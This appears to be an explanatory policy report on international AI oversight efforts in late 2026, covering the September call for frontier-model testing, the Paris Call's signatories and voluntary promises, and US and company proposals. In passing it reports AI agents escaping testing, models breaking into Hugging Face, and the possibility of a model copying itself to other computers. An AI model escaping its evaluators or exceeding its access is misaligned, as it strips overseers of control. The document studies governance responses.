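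Finance regulators do have power over banks, though, and in some countries over the companies that banks depend on. Britain can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which puts it under financial regulators' supervision. In July it announced that it would designate four American cloud companies. Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government adviser, suggested adding AI developers. Regulators could then examine how reliable a developer's service is and how it handles failures. British banks would still be unable to use a developer's newest model until the developer, and perhaps the American government, allowed it.

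## States and companies sign a common text, September to December 2026

Over the summer, the US government and a few companies had decided who could use the newest models. Other governments then tried to agree on their own rules. In September, more than twenty leaders called for compulsory safety tests. In November, six governments signed a weaker set of promises, but this time ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed too.

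### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports 22 endorsers. They included European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Kazakhstan, already in both the American and the Chinese groupings, also endorsed the text. The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it.

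The leaders cited AI agents' escapes from testing that summer. They want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards, share incident reports and make testing expertise available in every region. The leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

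The endorsers left the thresholds to later negotiations, and their call for mandatory testing has no legal effect until legislatures act on it. The EU's AI Act already required such testing, but Kenya, Singapore and South Africa had no such requirement.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had recently spoken to other leaders about a different institution, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

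At the Financial Stability Board, finance officials from the main economies, including the United States and China, agree on a standard, and each country then writes it into its own rules. Members review one another's progress and publish the results. The board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly list the developers whose models pose the greatest risks and report which countries supervise them properly.

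But the finance officials have regulators at home who can inspect a bank, fine it or shut it down. Few governments have anything similar for frontier models. If an AI board agreed on a test for hacking skills, the European Commission could use its powers to examine a developer's results, but no American federal regulator would have a clear legal duty to apply the test. The board would still give American and Chinese officials a technical forum like the ones they already use for banking.

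Canada has not pushed the idea very hard in public. When reporters asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether the country was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Speaking beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, Carney had also urged the United States, China and France to cooperate with Canada on regulation (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*). In November, the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders about enforcing the AI Act also asked them to back Canada's board, according to Uuk.

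### Who signed in Paris

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty people, in Paris and by video, to continue a discussion begun at the G7 summit in June. At that summit Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that countries needed an "international forum" to write AI guardrails and should not leave the task to companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU (2026).

The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the signatories from a statement by Carney's office. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were:

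- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States;
- Hugging Face, the American model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models had broken into;
- Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada;
- Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models;
- Domyn from Italy and Sakana AI from Japan;
- Synthesia, a British company that makes AI-generated videos.

Four civil society organisations signed as well: LawZero, which Bengio founded, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

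Only Mistral and Cohere have their headquarters in a country that signed. The other eight companies made promises to foreign governments though their home states did not sign, which is unusual given that Anthropic and OpenAI had negotiated mainly with Washington that summer. Their home states can still interfere, because a promise to let outsiders test a model has little effect if the White House asks the company to withhold the model, as happened to Britain in September.

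Shortly before the Call, Carney announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere, one of the signatories, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Depending on its terms, the investment may give Canada more influence over Cohere than the Call does, but it also gives the government a financial reason to be lenient with the company.

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Global News includes Japan among the endorsers, but the lists from Carney's office and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* do not. Macron claimed "commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but not every participant signed.

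Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan also has its own diplomatic project to promote. In April, Takaichi and Macron agreed to build on the G7's Hiroshima Process, and Macron supported her wish to host an AI summit in Japan, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

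BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that China, Google and Meta did not sign. dpa-AFX noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU members France, Finland and the Netherlands took part. Von der Leyen had endorsed the stricter September text, so the Commission's absence does not mean that it opposes common rules. But the Commission is the only authority that can already fine a frontier developer for breaking them.

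No African, Latin American or Southeast Asian government signed the Paris Call, whereas Kenya, Singapore and South Africa had all supported the September one.

### Promises without deadlines

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarizes the commitments in detail, based on a statement from Macron's office. None of the commitments has a binding deadline or a penalty, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación*.

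| Promise | Who has to act | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, developers and researchers | The framework never appears, but nobody in particular is to blame |
| Non-sensitive test results in a standard format, in a public repository | Whoever holds the results, mostly developers | A new model has no entry |
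| Access for qualified independent evaluators | Developers | An evaluator complains, if its contract allows |
| Early warnings of serious incidents | Developers and governments | A victim or journalist reveals an incident first |
| Means of interrupting a model | Developers | A shutdown fails when someone needs it |
| Secure channels for whistleblowers | Governments | A country has no such channel |
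| Clearer liability for large-scale harm | Governments | Victims still cannot tell whom to sue |

Outsiders could check the whistleblower channels and the repository fairly easily, but they would probably learn of a breach of the incident or shutdown commitments only after the damage was done.

### Testing and publication

Five of the ten companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had already made similar promises. All five signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included support for outside testing (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025), and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires independent evaluation of the most advanced models, with some exceptions. The Paris wording is looser because it commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

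In September, Google and Meta signed a voluntary document at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The six companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Google and Meta therefore made a comparable promise to their home government, but not to the six governments in Paris.

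The signatories in Paris agreed to focus their tests on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They plan to build on the work of the international network of government testing institutes. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, described evaluations of several interacting agents, rather than a single model, as "a mess".

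Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many are small organisations that could come to depend on a developer's fees. They compare the danger to the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from consulting for it. An evaluator may also own shares in a developer or hope to work there later. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for tests through a common fund, but ABC Color's summary mentions no such fund.

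The public repository would be more useful than another general promise to test. Companies already describe their tests in the OECD's questionnaire and in documents that accompany new models, but each chooses its own measures. With a common format, a health ministry in Sierra Leone could compare how two models handled the same biological weapons test before it signed a contract. The value of such comparisons depends on who decides which results are sensitive. If developers decide, they could publish the reassuring results and withhold those that might embarrass them. A list of the tests performed, including those with secret results, would make selective publication harder.

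### Incidents, shutdowns and whistleblowers

Companies that signed the EU's Code must already report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Those reports do not automatically go to the governments of Bahrain or Canada. The Paris signatories agreed to strengthen warnings about cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. If they build one, governments outside the EU could learn about an escaped agent from its developer rather than from news reports.

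Diario Huarpe compares the planned incident record to an aircraft's black box and says it would preserve an AI system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. Such logs would help investigators, but none of the other reports describes them, so the comparison may be the newspaper's own.

Developers can already stop a model that runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did on 12 June when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. A duty to keep a shutdown switch therefore adds little for OpenAI or Anthropic in normal conditions, though it could matter if a model copied itself to other computers.

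The promise is much harder to keep for Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish the weights of some of their models. Hugging Face can delete a file from its platform, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Diario Huarpe adds that the signatories named no international authority that could order a suspension, so the developer would still decide when to use the switch. In the EU, however, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, whether or not the company signed the Call.

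The governments in Paris plan whistleblower channels for reports of systemic risk, which need not involve a crime. The channels address a weakness that current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in June 2024. They wrote that ordinary protections cover reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet illegal, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except their employer.

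The EU's AI Office already accepts anonymous reports, and California protects employees who report catastrophic risks. A reporting channel in Norway or Bahrain would be new, but an engineer in San Francisco who used it might still be breaking a contract under American law. Canada or Norway could give the engineer a safe way to send the information but could not protect the engineer's job.

### Who pays for the damage

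The governments in Paris agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. If hackers used an American model to shut down hospitals in Canada, for example, the hospitals might sue the hackers, who are hard to find, or the developer, which could reply that it never intended or allowed the attack. Lawyers would also argue over which country's courts should hear the case.

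This may be the costliest promise on the list for companies, because a court can award damages far above any fine in the AI Act. It is also the one promise on which the EU has already retreated, as the Commission in 2025 dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for victims of AI to prove their case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law a separate directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from defects without proving negligence. That directive covers individuals rather than hospitals or banks, so it would not settle the Canadian example even if the attack happened in France.

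### Does a text without teeth help?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that without regulators to follow up on the Call "it will never work", because voluntary promises had not worked before. He said he had nothing against its content. After the Seoul commitments, frameworks came late and complaints achieved nothing, which supports his doubts about voluntary promises.

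Supporters of the Call can answer that voluntary practice sometimes leads to law. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now check cars and medical devices. AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks became part of the EU's Code and then of California's law. The signatories in Paris also recognised the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, so OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to argue later that governments should not regulate AI.

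The boiler owners, however, had a strong reason to cooperate, since anyone who skipped an inspection risked losing their factory in an explosion. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the damage its model causes. Clearer liability would change that, so whether the Call leads to clearer liability is a better test of it than the number of new signatories.

The Call remains open to new signatories. If Google signed, all three leading American developers would have accepted the same promises. If Kenya and Singapore signed, they could ask for the common tests to cover Swahili and Malay. China would be harder to include, because the text relies on a testing network that China does not belong to.

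### What Washington would accept

The American position changed over the autumn, mostly in tone. On 14 September Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Karadeglija. The document that the six companies signed at the White House that month made safety steps voluntary, and NPR interpreted it as a sign that the government planned no regulation for now.

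In October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bessent's appearance at Macron's meeting that month fitted this milder tone. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

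By then the administration accepted that AI carried risks and was willing to discuss them with other governments, but it still rejected binding limits on American companies. In February 2025 it had similarly refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, which China signed (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

European officials hope the midterm elections will weaken this resistance. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggest worries about AI and data centres contributed. Uuk writes that the Financial Times reported the EU was renewing its push for a global pact. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

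The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. A treaty would also need his cooperation and the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. An American law on testing might do more for other countries than a global pact, because it would apply directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, foreign governments would have no vote on it.

### The G20, the UN and a European hedge

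The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the group is unlikely to agree on strict rules then. Britain will chair the G20. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told Macron's meeting that he wanted AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, according to Libnanews. He also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British government wants to advance international standards and promote uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia.

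Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both home states, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa, the EU and the African Union. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board at a London summit in April 2009, and Britain could use its G20 presidency to launch Carney's technology board in the same way. But the G20 works by consensus, and a text that Washington, Beijing and New Delhi all accept may be as mild as the declaration from India's AI summit. Britain would probably get further with a narrow request, such as a common format for incident reports.

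António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had welcomed the September call. On 23 November he set a more ambitious timetable, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline. The UN's next Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027, is an obvious place to start, but Trump's September speech leaves little hope of American support.

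Some of the same European governments are also investing to depend less on the outcome. On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted eight large European companies at the Élysée Palace, and Stubb also attended. Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Von der Leyen said both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year. Another 80 firms presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, far less than the $500 billion Leicht thinks a group of democracies would need for a frontier programme.

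### The companies' own limits

Developers meanwhile proposed their own rules, mostly centred on the United States. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains how it would work. AI companies would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of the board seats. At first developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the American market.

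Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Altman supported the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. Either design would give the US government the final say. Hassabis wanted his tests to cover foreign models too, but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit them. Indonesia's government, for example, could benefit from the results but would have no obvious way to change the tests.

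On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal addresses a gap in the Paris Call, whose signatories set no common level of risk at which a developer must stop.

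OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as picking the right one from eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so developers could agree not to go below a certain score until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

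Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. This training could make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary text.

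Foreign governments would have trouble checking such a limit by themselves. To calculate perplexity, an institute needs the probability that the model gave to each word of a text. Developers seldom show their customers these probabilities in full. The institute also needs text that the model has not seen in training, and a way to compare models that divide words differently. The Paris signatories could ask for these measurements as part of their common evaluation framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris text, and Anthropic has already published its scores.
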